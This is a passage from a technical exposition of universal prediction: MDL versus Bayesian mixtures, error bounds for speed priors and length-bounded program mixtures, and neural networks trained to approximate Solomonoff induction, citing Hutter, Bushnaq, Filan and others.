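which is 1 if appending $b$ requires no longer program, one half if it requires one more bit, and so on. The correct bit scores below 1 at most $K$ times in the whole sequence, which looks even better than the mixture. But the scores of the two bits can add up to more than 1. In the example both bits score 1 at each of the first 1,023 steps, so a high score for the correct bit does not rule out an equally high score for the wrong one.

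Hutter bounds the scores of the wrong bits by comparing them with $M$. At each step, $M$ gives some probability to a first departure from the true sequence, and these probabilities add up to at most 1, as with the first zero after a run of ones. The corresponding values of $2^{-Km}$ are no larger. Dividing them by $2^{-Km(x)}$ gives the scores. Since $2^{-Km(x)}$ is at least $2^{-K}$, the scores of the wrong bits add up to at most $2^K$. For a sequence with a 500-bit program, this bound would allow the predictor to be maximally wrong for the first $2^{500}$ steps.

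Hutter also gives a bound proportional to $K^3$, but its constant depends on the machine and can be enormous. He shows this with a machine that treats its first 64 input bits as an instruction. All zeros makes it print zeros forever, all ones makes it run the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine, and every other pattern encodes a step at which the output changes from zeros to ones. This machine is reasonable by the usual standards, because programs for the ordinary machine need only a 64-bit prefix to run on it. But on an endless string of zeros, the dynamic predictor can make $2^{64}-2$ errors, while the mixture's total is about 44.

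### Why $2^{-K(x)}$ fails

Unlike $Km(x)$, $K(x)$ is defined using only programs that print $x$ and then halt. It differs from $-\log_2 M(x)$ by at most a logarithmic term, so one might expect $2^{-K(x)}$ to predict nearly as well as $M$.

A forecast, however, depends on the difference between $K(x0)$ and $K(x1)$, and one bit of difference doubles the odds. An approximation that is accurate to within a few bits can therefore get every forecast wrong. Hutter gives a machine on which this happens. It runs any halting program of an ordinary machine and appends a 1 to the output if the program is preceded by 1, or a 0 if it is preceded by 00. $K(x0)$ is then exactly one bit larger than $K(x1)$ for every $x$, so choosing the bit with the smaller $K$ always predicts a 1, even after a trillion zeros.

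The scores fail to converge because programs must halt. A program that prints $n$ zeros and stops must encode $n$, and so must a program that prints $n$ zeros and a one, so the two have similar lengths for most $n$. If programs need not halt, "zeros forever" has a fixed length, while a program that prints a one after $n$ zeros must still specify $n$. This difference in length grows for typical $n$, so scores based on $Km$, which does not require halting, do converge.

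### Data that involve chance

Even with $Km$, predicting from a single deterministic program fails when the data are random. A static predictor always forecasts 0 or 1 with certainty. A dynamic predictor's scores are powers of one half, so after rescaling them to sum to one, the possible forecasts are $\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac15,\tfrac45$ and so on. If the true probability of a one is $\tfrac5{12}$, the forecast is always wrong by at least $\tfrac1{12}$, however much data there is.

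This can lead to bad decisions. In another of Hutter's constructions, the machine copies its input to its output but holds back ones until it reads the next zero. A string ending in one therefore needs a program one bit longer than a string of the same length ending in zero, so on fair coin flips the dynamic predictor gives zero a probability of two thirds. Suppose the loss is 1 for wrongly predicting zero and $\tfrac23$ for wrongly predicting one. The predictor always chooses zero and loses $\tfrac12$ per step on average, while always choosing one would lose $\tfrac13$.

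Two-part MDL avoids this by selecting a probability distribution $\nu$ instead of a deterministic program. It maximises $w_\nu\,\nu(x)$, the prior weight times the probability of the data. In code lengths, it minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. If the true distribution $\mu$ is in the class, static and dynamic forecasts both converge to the true probabilities. For the dynamic version, rescaled to sum to one, Poland and Hutter bound the total expected squared error by

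$$\frac1{w_\mu}+\ln\frac1{w_\mu}.$$

The mixture's bound is only the second term. With $w_\mu=2^{-13}$, the bound is about 8,201 for the dynamic predictor and 9 for the mixture. The first term is necessary, up to a constant factor. For example, if $N$ equally weighted models include an endless string of ones and $N-1$ strings that switch to zeros at different steps, the dynamic predictor's total error is $(N-1)/2$.

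Squared error also hides a weakness of static prediction. After a long run of zeros from a fair coin, a static learner may select the model "always zeros" and assign probability zero to seeing a one. When a one appears, the learner's log loss is infinite. The mixture always keeps some weight on the fair coin, so its log loss stays finite.

### One draw from the posterior, or a short list

A learner can draw a program at random, with probability proportional to its posterior weight, instead of taking the shortest one. If the programs are deterministic, the drawn program errs at step $t$ with probability exactly $1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})$. By the total error bound, the expected number of errors is therefore at most $K\ln 2$. In the example, the expected number is 6.9, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 if the learner draws a new program at each step.

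The learner doesn't have to draw a new program at every step. It can keep a program until the program errs, then draw a replacement from the programs that still fit the data. The program in use always has the posterior distribution, because a program that survives a step is a random draw from the surviving programs, and so is any replacement. On a fixed sequence, the expected number of errors is the same as with a new draw at every step, and in the example the learner needs about eight draws in total. But drawing exactly from the posterior over all programs is no more computable than $M$, since one could estimate the forecasts of $M$ by drawing many times.

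Drawing a single program leads to more errors when the data are random. Suppose 70 per cent of the bits are ones. Someone who knows this predicts a one every time and errs on 30 per cent of the steps. A learner who draws a deterministic program predicts a one about 70 per cent of the time, so it errs on $0.7\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=42$ per cent of them, indefinitely. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that the loss bound for mixtures rules out such a lasting excess for a forecaster who follows the mixture's best guess. Drawing a probabilistic model and following its best guess also avoids the problem once the posterior is concentrated near the true distribution. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) gives a bound for one class of probabilistic models, linear systems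 with noise. The bound holds with high probability for a single model drawn from a posterior that favors models with low past error.

The learner can also average the predictions of the $k$ heaviest programs, replacing any that fails with the next heaviest. The total error bound for truncated mixtures applies only after the true program joins the list, and only if it stays there. In the example, if the list always takes the programs whose exceptions are due soonest, one of its $k$ programs fails at every step until fewer than $k$ exceptions remain.

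| Predictor in the 1,024-program example | Expected errors, or total probability on wrong bits |
|---|---|
| Static, earliest exception first | 1,024 |
| Dynamic, ties by coin toss | 512.5 |
| Average of the 10 heaviest | 104 |
| Average of the 100 heaviest | 13.8 |
| Static, ties at random | 7.5 |
| One draw from the posterior | 6.9 |
| Average of all 1,025 | 6.9 |
| Majority of all 1,025 | 1 |

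A majority vote among the ten heaviest would also err only once here, but a different arrangement defeats it. If the exceptions fail in groups of ten, the list can consist of ten programs that all fail at the next step, and the vote errs about a hundred times. With equal weights, each mistaken vote eliminates at least half of the list, so a list of $k$ programs improves the worst case by a factor of order $k$. Against $2^K$ possible competitors, that is a small gain unless $k$ is itself exponentially large. (An imitator can use a short list differently, by taking the lowest probability that any of its top hypotheses gives to an action.)

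A short list does better if its members are chosen to complement one another. *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) approximates one kind of statistical posterior with $m$ members, and the penalty vanishes rapidly as $m$ grows. That result concerns statistical models rather than programs, and it doesn't apply to a list of the hypotheses with the most weight.

### Does MDL do well on natural model classes?

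Defenders of MDL can reply that these examples are contrived. Hutter himself does not suggest that prediction from $Km$ fails on sequences that occur in practice, and he expects that mild extra assumptions may be enough to guarantee good performance.

Static MDL can have a total error of order $2^K$ even when predicting coin flips with an unknown frequency of heads, one of the simplest model classes. Poland and Hutter (2004) show this in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, using an example where the true coin is fair and its $2^K-1$ competitors have frequencies of $\tfrac12+\tfrac14$, $\tfrac12+\tfrac18$, $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{16}$ and so on, all with the same weight. It takes about $4^j$ flips to tell the $j$th competitor from a fair coin, and the squared error during those flips is about $4^{-j}$ per flip, so each competitor adds roughly the same amount to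 the total. For $K=20$, the total expected squared error is at least 12,483, while the mixture's is below 7.

But this class is strange, because its code for a frequency within $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ of one half is as short as its code for three quarters. If frequencies closer to the true one need longer codes, as they do when each binary digit adds a bit to the code, the total error of static MDL is of order $K$. The constant in the proof is large, but in simulations the total was no more than about half of $K$. The result extends to smooth transformations of such frequencies, and for a class of $N$ models the bound is of order $N+K$. Even in the bad case, the expected error at step $n$ is at most of order $K/n$, so most of the total comes extremely late. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) also cites earlier results in which MDL does well on independent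 draws from a fixed distribution.

So the reply holds for many ordinary statistical models, but it relies on evidence against wrong models building up steadily, a property that programs lack. Each coin flip gives some evidence against every wrong frequency. A program with a timed exception faces no such evidence until the step where the exception occurs, and in the 1,024-program example the errors begin immediately. Poland and Hutter say it is not obvious how, or whether, their argument could extend from coin flips to computable sources in general.

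On an ordinary machine, we can expect few errors for a different reason. An exception built by adding instructions to a rule is longer than the rule, so a static predictor never selects it while the rule fits. In the toy case with 18-bit exceptions, the mixture gives the 10-bit rule only a 20 per cent chance of surviving, while a static predictor that ignores the exceptions gives it a 100 per cent chance. The static forecast is better if the rule is correct, but if one of the exceptions is correct, it gives the break zero probability, while the mixture gives it a small positive probability.

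This covers exceptions to the true rule, but when the true program is complicated, simpler rules with exceptions may also fit the data, and some of these may be shorter than the true program. No one has shown that there is a universal machine on which they cause only a moderate number of errors. Hutter's $K^3$ bound would show this if its constant were small, and he thinks whether such a machine exists is probably the most interesting open question about this kind of prediction.

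For learners with a restricted model class, *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* concludes that MDL requires a careful choice of class and prior in practice. The mixture, which the paper calls a "very large (infinite) weighted committee", converges quickly even with an unfavorable class, but requires more computation. Both methods need the class to contain the true source or something close to it. Otherwise, as *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* notes, either can fail very badly.

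## Limits on program length and running time

A learner can average over many programs and still finish each calculation if it limits the programs it uses. It can leave out programs above a certain length, running time or memory use, or keep slow programs but give them less weight. It can also train a neural network to imitate the resulting mixture, which moves most of the computation into training.

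### A mixture with hard cut-offs

Suppose a learner uses programs of at most 40 bits and runs each for at most a million steps per prediction. There are about $2^{41}$ such programs, so one prediction takes up to $2\times10^{18}$ steps. A computer that performs a trillion steps per second would need 25 days for it. With 60-bit programs it would need about 73,000 years. The learner also has to store a weight for every program, or else recompute the weights from the full record each time. (Hutter's agent AIXItl applies the same two limits, on length and time, to programs that choose actions.)

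Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives an error bound for a mixture of this kind. Each data point has an input $x_n$ and a label $y_n$, which is 0 or 1. A program reads the input and outputs a probability that the label is 1. The machine stops after $t$ steps, or earlier if the program runs out of memory. Every program is $T$ bits long and has a prior weight of $2^{-T}$. This prior still favors simple programs. If a program needs only $\ell$ of its bits, the other $T-\ell$ can take any values without changing its output, so its versions have a total weight of $2^{-\ell}$.

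Let $P^*$ be any program that meets the limits, and let $|P^*|$ be the number of bits it needs. The mixture includes $P^*$ with a weight of at least $2^{-|P^*|}$, so it gives the whole sequence of labels at least $2^{-|P^*|}$ times the probability that $P^*$ gives it. In terms of log loss,

$$\text{loss of the mixture}\;\le\;\text{loss of }P^*+|P^*|.$$

The mixture therefore does at most $|P^*|$ bits worse than $P^*$ in total, however long the data. Bushnaq states the bound for expected losses and doubts that this part of his work is new. The bound is useful because it requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, whereas much of statistical learning theory assumes that they are independent draws from one distribution.

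The bound compares the mixture with the best program in the class, which may itself predict poorly. If the true source is $\mu$, the mixture's expected excess loss over $\mu$ is at most $|P^*|$ plus the excess loss of $P^*$, which can grow forever. Suppose a 200-bit program loses 0.05 bits more per label than the true source does, and a 5,000-bit program loses 0.01 bits more. After a million labels, the short program gives a bound of 50,200 bits and the long one 15,000. The short program gives the better bound only for the first 120,000 labels.

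The guarantee is useful only if some program within the limits predicts the data well. In *Proof idea*, an earlier sketch of the argument, Bushnaq calls such data "efficiently predictable". A reader objected that a short program can run for an enormous time, and that no computable function of program length bounds the running time. Bushnaq accepts this and treats efficient predictability as an assumption about the data. He points out that people predict many things with a feasible amount of computation, but says he does not know why this is possible.

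### When every program has failed

Another reader of *Proof idea* asked what happens if the data rule out every program in the bounded class. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, some program always fits the data, even if it just stores them verbatim. With a length limit, every program that fits may be too long to include.

Suppose programs are limited to 40 bits and the data are 60 coin flips. There are fewer than $2^{41}$ such programs, and each prints only one 60-bit string, so the chance that any of them matches the data is below $2^{-19}$, or about one in 500,000. If none matches, the mixture gives the data probability zero, and the formula for the next forecast divides zero by zero.

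Bushnaq avoids this by having programs output probabilities. A program that always outputs a probability of one half takes few bits to specify, and no data can rule it out. On fair coin flips, its log loss is one bit per flip, the same as that of the true distribution.

Letting programs assign probabilities also keeps rules that are usually right. Suppose a 100-bit rule fails on 1 per cent of the labels. A deterministic program for the rule is eliminated at its first failure. If ten more bits are enough to make the program give its guess a probability of 0.99, it stays in the mixture and loses about 0.08 bits per label, or about 808 bits over 10,000 labels. The mixture then loses at most about 918 bits, which is the program's loss plus its 110-bit length. The bound is still infinite, and so uninformative, for a program that gives probability zero to something that happens.

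### A change after a million labels

As an example of changing data, Bushnaq mentions a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to classify pictures taken indoors. Suppose the first million pictures are outdoor ones, and a 200-bit program classifies only outdoor pictures well, while a 500-bit program classifies both kinds well. (Real classifiers need far more bits.) Both programs give their guesses a probability of 0.99, and their guesses on outdoor pictures are the same.

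The short program starts with $2^{300}$ times the weight of the long one. The million outdoor pictures do not change this ratio, because both programs predict them identically. When the indoor pictures arrive, the mixture at first predicts as the short program does and makes mistakes. Each picture that the long program gets right and the short one gets wrong multiplies the odds in favor of the long program by 99, or about 6.6 bits. The long program therefore has more weight after 46 such pictures, by which time the mixture has lost roughly 300 bits more than the long program. The mixture predicts well from then on.

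All this is within the 500-bit bound, which allows about 200 bits of excess loss while the mixture shifts its weight to the short program and 300 more after the change.

If the learner had limited programs to 400 bits, it would have made virtually the same forecasts for the outdoor pictures. It would then have kept making the short program's mistakes on the indoor pictures, unless another program under 400 bits did better. The learner could not have told from the first million labels that the limit was too low.

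The long program is like the short one with an exception added, although here the exception is correct. Bushnaq's programs receive only the current input, so an exception has to depend on something in that input. A program could switch its behavior on indoor pictures, or on pictures with a date stamp after 2030, but it could not count a million inputs and then switch.

### Weighing programs by their speed

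Under a hard time limit, a program that finishes just in time gets no penalty for its running time, while one that takes a step longer is excluded. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a prior that gradually reduces the weight of slower programs. He wanted a general method that was computable, unlike $M$, and that avoided the ad hoc choices of MDL, which usually requires someone to specify a class of models first.

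Schmidhuber's speed prior comes from an algorithm called FAST, which in phase $i$ runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps in phase 20 and twice as many in phase 21. A program therefore prints $x$ by phase $i$ exactly when its length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most $i$. The prior weights phase $i$ by $2^{-i}$ and each program in it by a further factor of $2^{-\ell(p)}$.

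Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, this amounts to

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sum runs over the programs that print $x$ and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps program $p$ takes to do so. They also introduce a variant that counts the length only once:

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

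Adding one bit to a program lowers its weight as much as doubling its running time under $S_{Kt}$, and as much as quadrupling it under $S_{\text{Fast}}$. Suppose a 100-bit program prints the data in a billion steps and a 120-bit program prints them in a thousand. $M$ gives the shorter program about a million times as much weight as the longer one. $S_{Kt}$ gives the two almost equal weight, since the shorter program is also a million times slower. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ the shorter program again has about a million times as much weight, because the difference in length counts twice.

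### Why slow strings have little probability

Under either prior, the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps have a small total probability, which for $S_{Kt}$ is at most $1/t$. To avoid counting the same outputs twice, this total includes only those strings whose proper prefixes can all be printed within $t$ steps. None of these strings is a prefix of another, so none of the programs that print them is a prefix of another either. By Kraft's inequality, the weights $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of these programs sum to at most 1. Each program takes more than $t$ steps, so dividing each weight by the program's running time leaves a total of at most $1/t$.

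Printing $n$ bits takes at least $n$ steps, so the probability under $S_{Kt}$ that the output reaches length $n$ is at most $1/n$. Even a string of zeros loses probability as it grows. If an $\ell$-bit program prints one zero per step, its term after $n$ zeros is $2^{-\ell}/n$, compared with $2^{-\ell}$ under $M$. The lost probability here goes to the outcome "no more output" rather than to a wrong bit, so rescaling the forecasts for 0 and 1 to sum to one removes much of the loss.

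Filan and colleagues also prove that slow programs eventually contribute a negligible share of $S_{Kt}$ if a fast enough program fits the data. Suppose an $\ell$-bit program prints the first $n$ bits of the data in $f(n)$ steps, and $g(n)$ grows faster than $f(n)$. The programs that need at least $g(n)$ steps contribute at most $1/g(n)$ to $S_{Kt}$, while the fast program alone contributes at least $2^{-\ell}/f(n)$. The ratio of the slow programs' contribution to the fast program's is therefore at most $2^{\ell}f(n)/g(n)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, though it may stay large for a long time. With a 100-bit program that takes $n$ steps and slower programs that take $n^2$, this bound falls below 1 only once $n$ exceeds about $10^{30}$.

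### The loss theorem

The proof of the total error bound carries over to speed priors with one extra term. Suppose an $\ell$-bit program prints the true sequence and takes $f(n)$ steps for the first $n$ bits. Then $S_{Kt}(x_{1:n})$ is at least $2^{-\ell}/f(n)$, and the total error over those bits is at most

$$\ell\ln2+\ln f(n).$$

If $f$ is a polynomial, the second term is of order $\log n$. For a 100-bit program that takes $n^2$ steps, the limit is 97 over the first million bits and 125 over the first trillion, compared with 69 over all time for $M$. The bound therefore allows infinitely many errors, but at a rapidly falling rate.

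Filan and colleagues prove a more general result for data that involve chance. Let $L_n$ be the expected loss over $n$ steps of someone who knows the true distribution $\mu$, with each loss between 0 and 1. A predictor that uses $S_{Kt}$ has an expected excess loss of at most

$$2D_n+2\sqrt{L_nD_n},\qquad D_n=O(\log n).$$

The theorem requires that some algorithm compute the probabilities of $\mu$ to within a constant factor in polynomial time. In the worst case, the excess is of order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, which is small relative to $n$. The constants depend on $\mu$, so the theorem gives no common bound for all polynomial-time sources.

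The proof uses a machine that turns coin flips into data from $\mu$. The machine reads its input as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and assigns each possible output $x$ an interval of width $\mu(x)$. It prints a bit once the input so far leaves only one possible value for it. The shortest input that produces $x$ has at most $-\log_2 \mu(x) + 2$ bits, and the machine processes it in polynomial time. $S_{Kt}(x)$ is therefore at least $\mu(x)$ divided by a polynomial, and the logarithm of that polynomial gives the $O(\log n)$ term.

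The same argument fails for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, which counts program length twice, so that $\mu(x)^2$ replaces $\mu(x)$. For coin flips the squared probability is $2^{-2n}$, and the resulting bound on total loss grows in proportion to $n$. The forecasts themselves could also go wrong. If 70 per cent of the bits are ones, squaring and rescaling turns a forecast of 0.7 into $0.49/(0.49+0.09)$, or about 0.84. This rough calculation proves nothing, because constant factors could change the figure, but Filan and colleagues also suspect that the theorem is false for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ when chance is involved. They prove a logarithmic bound only for deterministic sequences that a program can print in polynomial time.

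### The time needed to compute a speed prior

Both speed priors are computable in the sense that an algorithm can approximate them to within any chosen percentage. The algorithm runs FAST until the remaining phases can contribute very little. After $k$ phases it has used $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps.

For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the remaining contribution is at most $2^{-k}$. Twenty phases, or about 40 million steps, reduce it to one in a million. For $S_{Kt}$ the available bound on the remainder is only $2/(k+1)$, because there are very many long programs that run quickly. Getting that bound down to one in a million takes two million phases, and the number of steps then has about 600,000 digits. In practice the remainder has to be small relative to the probability of the data, which is itself usually tiny. For a string of $n$ bits, Filan and colleagues obtain these results:

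| | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | $S_{Kt}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Time sufficient for any string | Exponential in $n$ | Doubly exponential in $n$ |
| Polynomial time for every string | Impossible | Impossible |
| Time sufficient along a sequence that a program prints in polynomial time | Polynomial | Exponential in a polynomial of $n$ |
| Errors on such a sequence | $O(\log n)$ | $O(\log n)$ |
| Bound for polynomial-time sources with chance | Open | Proved |

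The impossibility results use the same kind of contrary sequence as the proof that $M$ is incomputable. If a polynomial-time algorithm could closely approximate one of the priors, a program could print the contrary sequence in polynomial time. The predictor would then be wrong at every step, which contradicts the $O(\log n)$ bound on its errors.

There is an older method that does run in polynomial time. In 1989, Vladimir Vovk constructed a predictor for sources whose probabilities are computable within a polynomial limit that the user fixes in advance. It has no guarantee for sources that need a higher polynomial. $S_{Kt}$ covers every polynomial at once, but nobody can compute it quickly. (Whether some cleverer polynomial-time learner could compete with all efficient predictors depends on assumptions from cryptography.)

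### What a time penalty does to exceptions

A time penalty barely affects the simplest gerrymandered programs. A timed exception only has to run the rule, count the steps and depart from the rule at a chosen count. Filan and colleagues build such a program for another purpose. They need to show that the probability of the wrong next bit under $S_{\text{Fast}}$ is not too small to compute, because a learner predicting with $S_{\text{Fast}}$ has to estimate the probabilities of both the right and the wrong bit. Their program runs the rule until it has printed $n$ bits, prints whichever bit they choose, and stops. It uses $2\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$ and a fixed number for the instructions, and the counting takes $O(n\log n)$ steps.

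The counter adds almost nothing to the running time if the rule takes $n^2$ steps, but could multiply it by a factor of order $\log n$ if the rule takes one step per bit. After a million bits this factor is about 20, which lowers the exception's weight as much as four or five extra bits of program would. Under $S_{Kt}$, a timed exception that is 60 bits longer than the rule would have about $2^{-64}$ of the rule's weight instead of $2^{-60}$, ignoring constant factors.

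$S_{\text{Fast}}$ reduces the weight of the same exception to about $2^{-120}$, because it counts the exception's length twice, not because of the exception's running time. In the earlier toy case with a 10-bit rule and 1,024 exceptions of 18 bits, the exceptions held 80 per cent of the posterior. If all the programs run equally fast, $S_{Kt}$ leaves this figure unchanged and $S_{\text{Fast}}$ lowers it to 1.5 per cent. Counting length twice helps only if exceptions are longer than the rule. With 1,024 exceptions of 12 bits and a 13-bit rule, it doubles the weight of the exceptions relative to the rule. And if the data do contain an exception, $S_{\text{Fast}}$ loses about twice as many bits when it occurs.

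Time penalties matter more when the trigger takes many steps to compute. The program whose trigger is the first place where π has twelve 7s in a row is short, but it has to compute digits of π to detect that step. Suppose this takes $n^2$ steps, while the rule takes $n$. At step number $10^{12}$, the program's weight falls by a factor of $10^{12}$ relative to the rule's. This is a penalty of 40 bits, about as many as the program would need to write the step number in binary. A round number such as $10^{100}$ is short to describe and easy to compare with a counter, so exceptions at round numbers keep their advantage.

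An exception may also start a slow computation after the switch. The speed priors do not penalize the program for this in advance, because they depend only on the steps it has taken to print the data so far. Once it switches, the penalty depends on how much time it has already used. Suppose the first bit after the switch takes $10^{12}$ steps. If the rule takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ bits, it has used $10^{12}$ steps after a million bits, so the extra work doubles the total and adds one bit to the penalty under $S_{Kt}$. After a thousand bits, the same work would have added about 20 bits. A cap on the time for each prediction would remove the slow continuation at any stage. This difference can matter for programs that simulate whole agents, among others.

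A length limit removes every exception that makes a program too long. If the rule has 80 bits and the limit is 100, exceptions that add more than 20 bits are removed. Each remaining exception has more weight than any that was removed. On a machine where every exception adds at least 40 bits, the same limit would remove them all, but it would also exclude a true rule of 101 bits. The learner can't set the limit just above the length of the true rule, because that length is unknown.

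### Networks trained on the outputs of random programs

Running every program again for each prediction is wasteful if the learner has many sequences to predict. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, instead ran random programs in advance and trained neural networks to predict their outputs. Their target is a version of the universal prior with three limits:

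$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\;U^{s}(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

for strings $x$ of at most $n$ symbols, where $U^s(p)$ is the output of program $p$ after $s$ steps. Sampling from this prior is easy, since one feeds random bits to the machine and stops it at the limits. With enough samples, the network that minimises average log loss is the one whose forecasts match those of the prior, after rescaling them to sum to one. This assumes that the network can represent the forecasts and that training finds them, which Grau-Moya and colleagues call unrealistic.

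The researchers ran programs for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and up to 256 output symbols. The networks included Transformers, the design behind large language models, and LSTMs, an older kind that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Larger networks predicted better. The researchers had no exact answer to compare them with, so they computed a loose upper limit on the ideal loss from shortened versions of the programs that had produced the data. All the networks had a lower loss than this limit.

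A second experiment used data from sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of recent bits. An efficient algorithm computes the ideal mixture over these sources, which allowed an exact comparison. The largest Transformer and LSTM matched the ideal mixture on sequences of 256 bits, the training length. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the Transformers failed while the LSTMs still predicted fairly well. Training on random programs also slightly improved the Transformers' accuracy on a separate set of algorithmic tasks.

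These experiments show that a network can learn to behave like a mixture on typical data, but they provide little evidence about rare exceptions. Each network trained on 64 million (about $2^{26}$) sequences, in 500,000 batches of 128. A gerrymandered program with a prior weight of $2^{-60}$ would have about a one in 17 billion chance of appearing at least once in that sample. The network's forecast after such an exception depends on how it generalises from other programs. An exception after the 256th symbol cannot appear in the training data.

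Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, work out what a network loses by only approximating the mixture. Let $\eta$ be the network's average log loss over a whole sequence, minus that of the exact mixture, when the data come from the mixture. If the true source has prior weight $w$, the network's total expected squared error is at most

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

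The exact mixture has a bound of the same order as the first term alone. For a source with $w=2^{-20}$ and a gap of $\eta=0.001$ bits, the first term is 20 and the second is 1,049. In a universal mixture the second term is of order $\eta\,2^{K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the source, so the bound is again exponential in $K$, as it was for single-program predictors.

Li and Teng also show that the second term is unavoidable. If the mixture gives an opening sequence a probability of $2^{-20}$, replacing the 1,048 forecasts that follow it with coin flips raises the average loss by at most 0.001 bits, because the opening is so rare. But if the true source always produces that opening and then continues deterministically, the change adds 524 to the total squared error. A network could plausibly have such a defect in its forecasts of the first bits after an unlikely exception, since predicting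 them badly barely raises its training loss.

The average case is much better. If the true source is a random draw from the prior that generated the training data, the expected extra squared error is at most $\eta\ln2$, or 0.0007 in this example. Sources on which the network fails badly are therefore unlikely to be drawn. Li and Teng suggest giving an important but rare family of sources its own share of the training data. With a share of 1 per cent, the term $\eta/w$ becomes $\eta/0.01$ for an average over that family, however rare it was before. They report that they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs and then checked them. Their results for finite training data apply to sequences no longer than those used in training, and they leave longer sequences as an open problem.

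Later work has changed the training data or the target. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) also trains on random computation, but its theory uses machines that halt after printing a string, whereas Grau-Moya and colleagues use machines that can keep printing. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes two projects from the same year. Cowsik and colleagues evolve the random-program generator together with the network, and Shaw and colleagues train a network to approximate MDL instead of the mixture. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* argues that an ideal learner in this setting would keep a prior over universal machines as well as over programs, though this is as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

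### Averaging over network weights

A neural network can take the place of the programs themselves. Each setting of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) computes some function, and a Bayesian learner can average over all settings. Bushnaq proves a bound for this case in which volume replaces program length. The prior is uniform over a box of possible settings. For a chosen setting $w^*$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, let $V$ be the fraction of the box whose settings agree with $w^*$ on every possible input, to within $\varepsilon$ bits in the log-probability of each label. Then, after $N$ labels,

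$$\text{loss of the mixture}\;\le\;\text{loss of }w^*+\log_2\frac1V+N\varepsilon .$$

The proof keeps only those settings' contribution to the average. Their total prior weight is $V$, and each gives every label at least $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times the probability that $w^*$ gives it. As with programs, the inputs may come from any source and may change over time.

A smaller tolerance $\varepsilon$ reduces the last term but also shrinks $V$. Suppose that halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies $V$ by $2^{-1000}$, starting from $V=1$ at $\varepsilon=1$. For a million labels, the best tolerance is about 0.0014 bits, and the two extra terms add up to about 10,900 bits. For a hundred million labels, they add up to about 17,500 bits. The excess per label falls, but the total excess grows with the logarithm of $N$, whereas the bound for programs adds only a fixed number of bits. Bushnaq leaves open whether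 $V$ shrinks in this way for practical networks.

It is also uncertain whether network weights favor short programs. A critic of *Proof idea* argued that in a continuous class of models, program length affects the error only through the prior, which adds a constant, while the main term grows with the logarithm of the amount of data. Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over weights already favors short programs. Some layers can simulate a universal machine and others can store its program, and a shorter program leaves more weights free to take any value, so it occupies a larger volume of weight space.

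He has not fully proved this reply. In *From SLT to AIT* he conjectures that a mixture over bounded programs can match a mixture over network weights, given enough time and memory. He thinks the converse is false for networks in general but may hold for those that can simulate a bounded universal machine, such as Transformers that write out intermediate steps. In his constructions, however, the unused weights disturb the simulation, and removing the disturbance multiplies the program length in the bound by a factor above 1. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a related theorem that in wide networks, a disproportionate share of the weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks can also compute. They note that nobody knows yet whether this preference extends to all short programs.

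Even a proof would apply only to exact Bayesian averaging, which no one carries out on a large network. Ordinary training adjusts a single setting of the weights step by step, and Bushnaq regards it as an approximation to the Bayesian method that takes less computation. He says Bayesian learning can solve parity, the task of telling whether a hidden subset of the input bits has an odd number of ones, but step-by-step training can't.

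## The choice of universal machine and the limits of computable predictors

All the error bounds so far measure programs by their length in bits, which depends on the machine that runs them. A theorem limits how far two machines can differ, but it concerns the exact universal prior, which no learner can compute. Defenders of Solomonoff induction use this theorem to argue that the choice of machine stops mattering once there are enough data.

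### The invariance theorem

Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines. $U$ can simulate $V$ if its input begins with a description of $V$, which takes some number of bits $c$. Any program for $V$ prints the same output on $U$ once this description stands in front of it, so for every string $x$

$$K_U(x)\le K_V(x)+c .$$

The same reasoning with the machines swapped gives a constant for the other direction. Neither constant depends on $x$.

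The universal prior satisfies a similar inequality, $M_U(x)\ge 2^{-c}M_V(x)$. If coin flips fill the input tape of $U$, they begin with the description of $V$ with probability $2^{-c}$, and $U$ then behaves as $V$ would on the remaining flips. The cumulative log loss of a learner who uses $U$ is therefore at most $c$ bits more than that of one who uses $V$, however long the data.

Suppose $c$ is 1,000 bits, the size of 125 characters of text, which is short for a program that interprets another programming language. Over a million bits of data, the learner with the less suitable machine loses at most 0.001 bits more per bit on average, which hardly matters. Over 200 bits, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because it allows that learner to lose 1,000 bits more than the other, while giving every bit a probability of one half loses only 200 bits in total. The theorem also doesn't fix which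 strings count as simple. A string of 200 zeros might need 15 bits on $V$ and a patternless string of the same length 210, but a difference of up to 1,000 bits could reverse their order on $U$.

### A machine that favors grue

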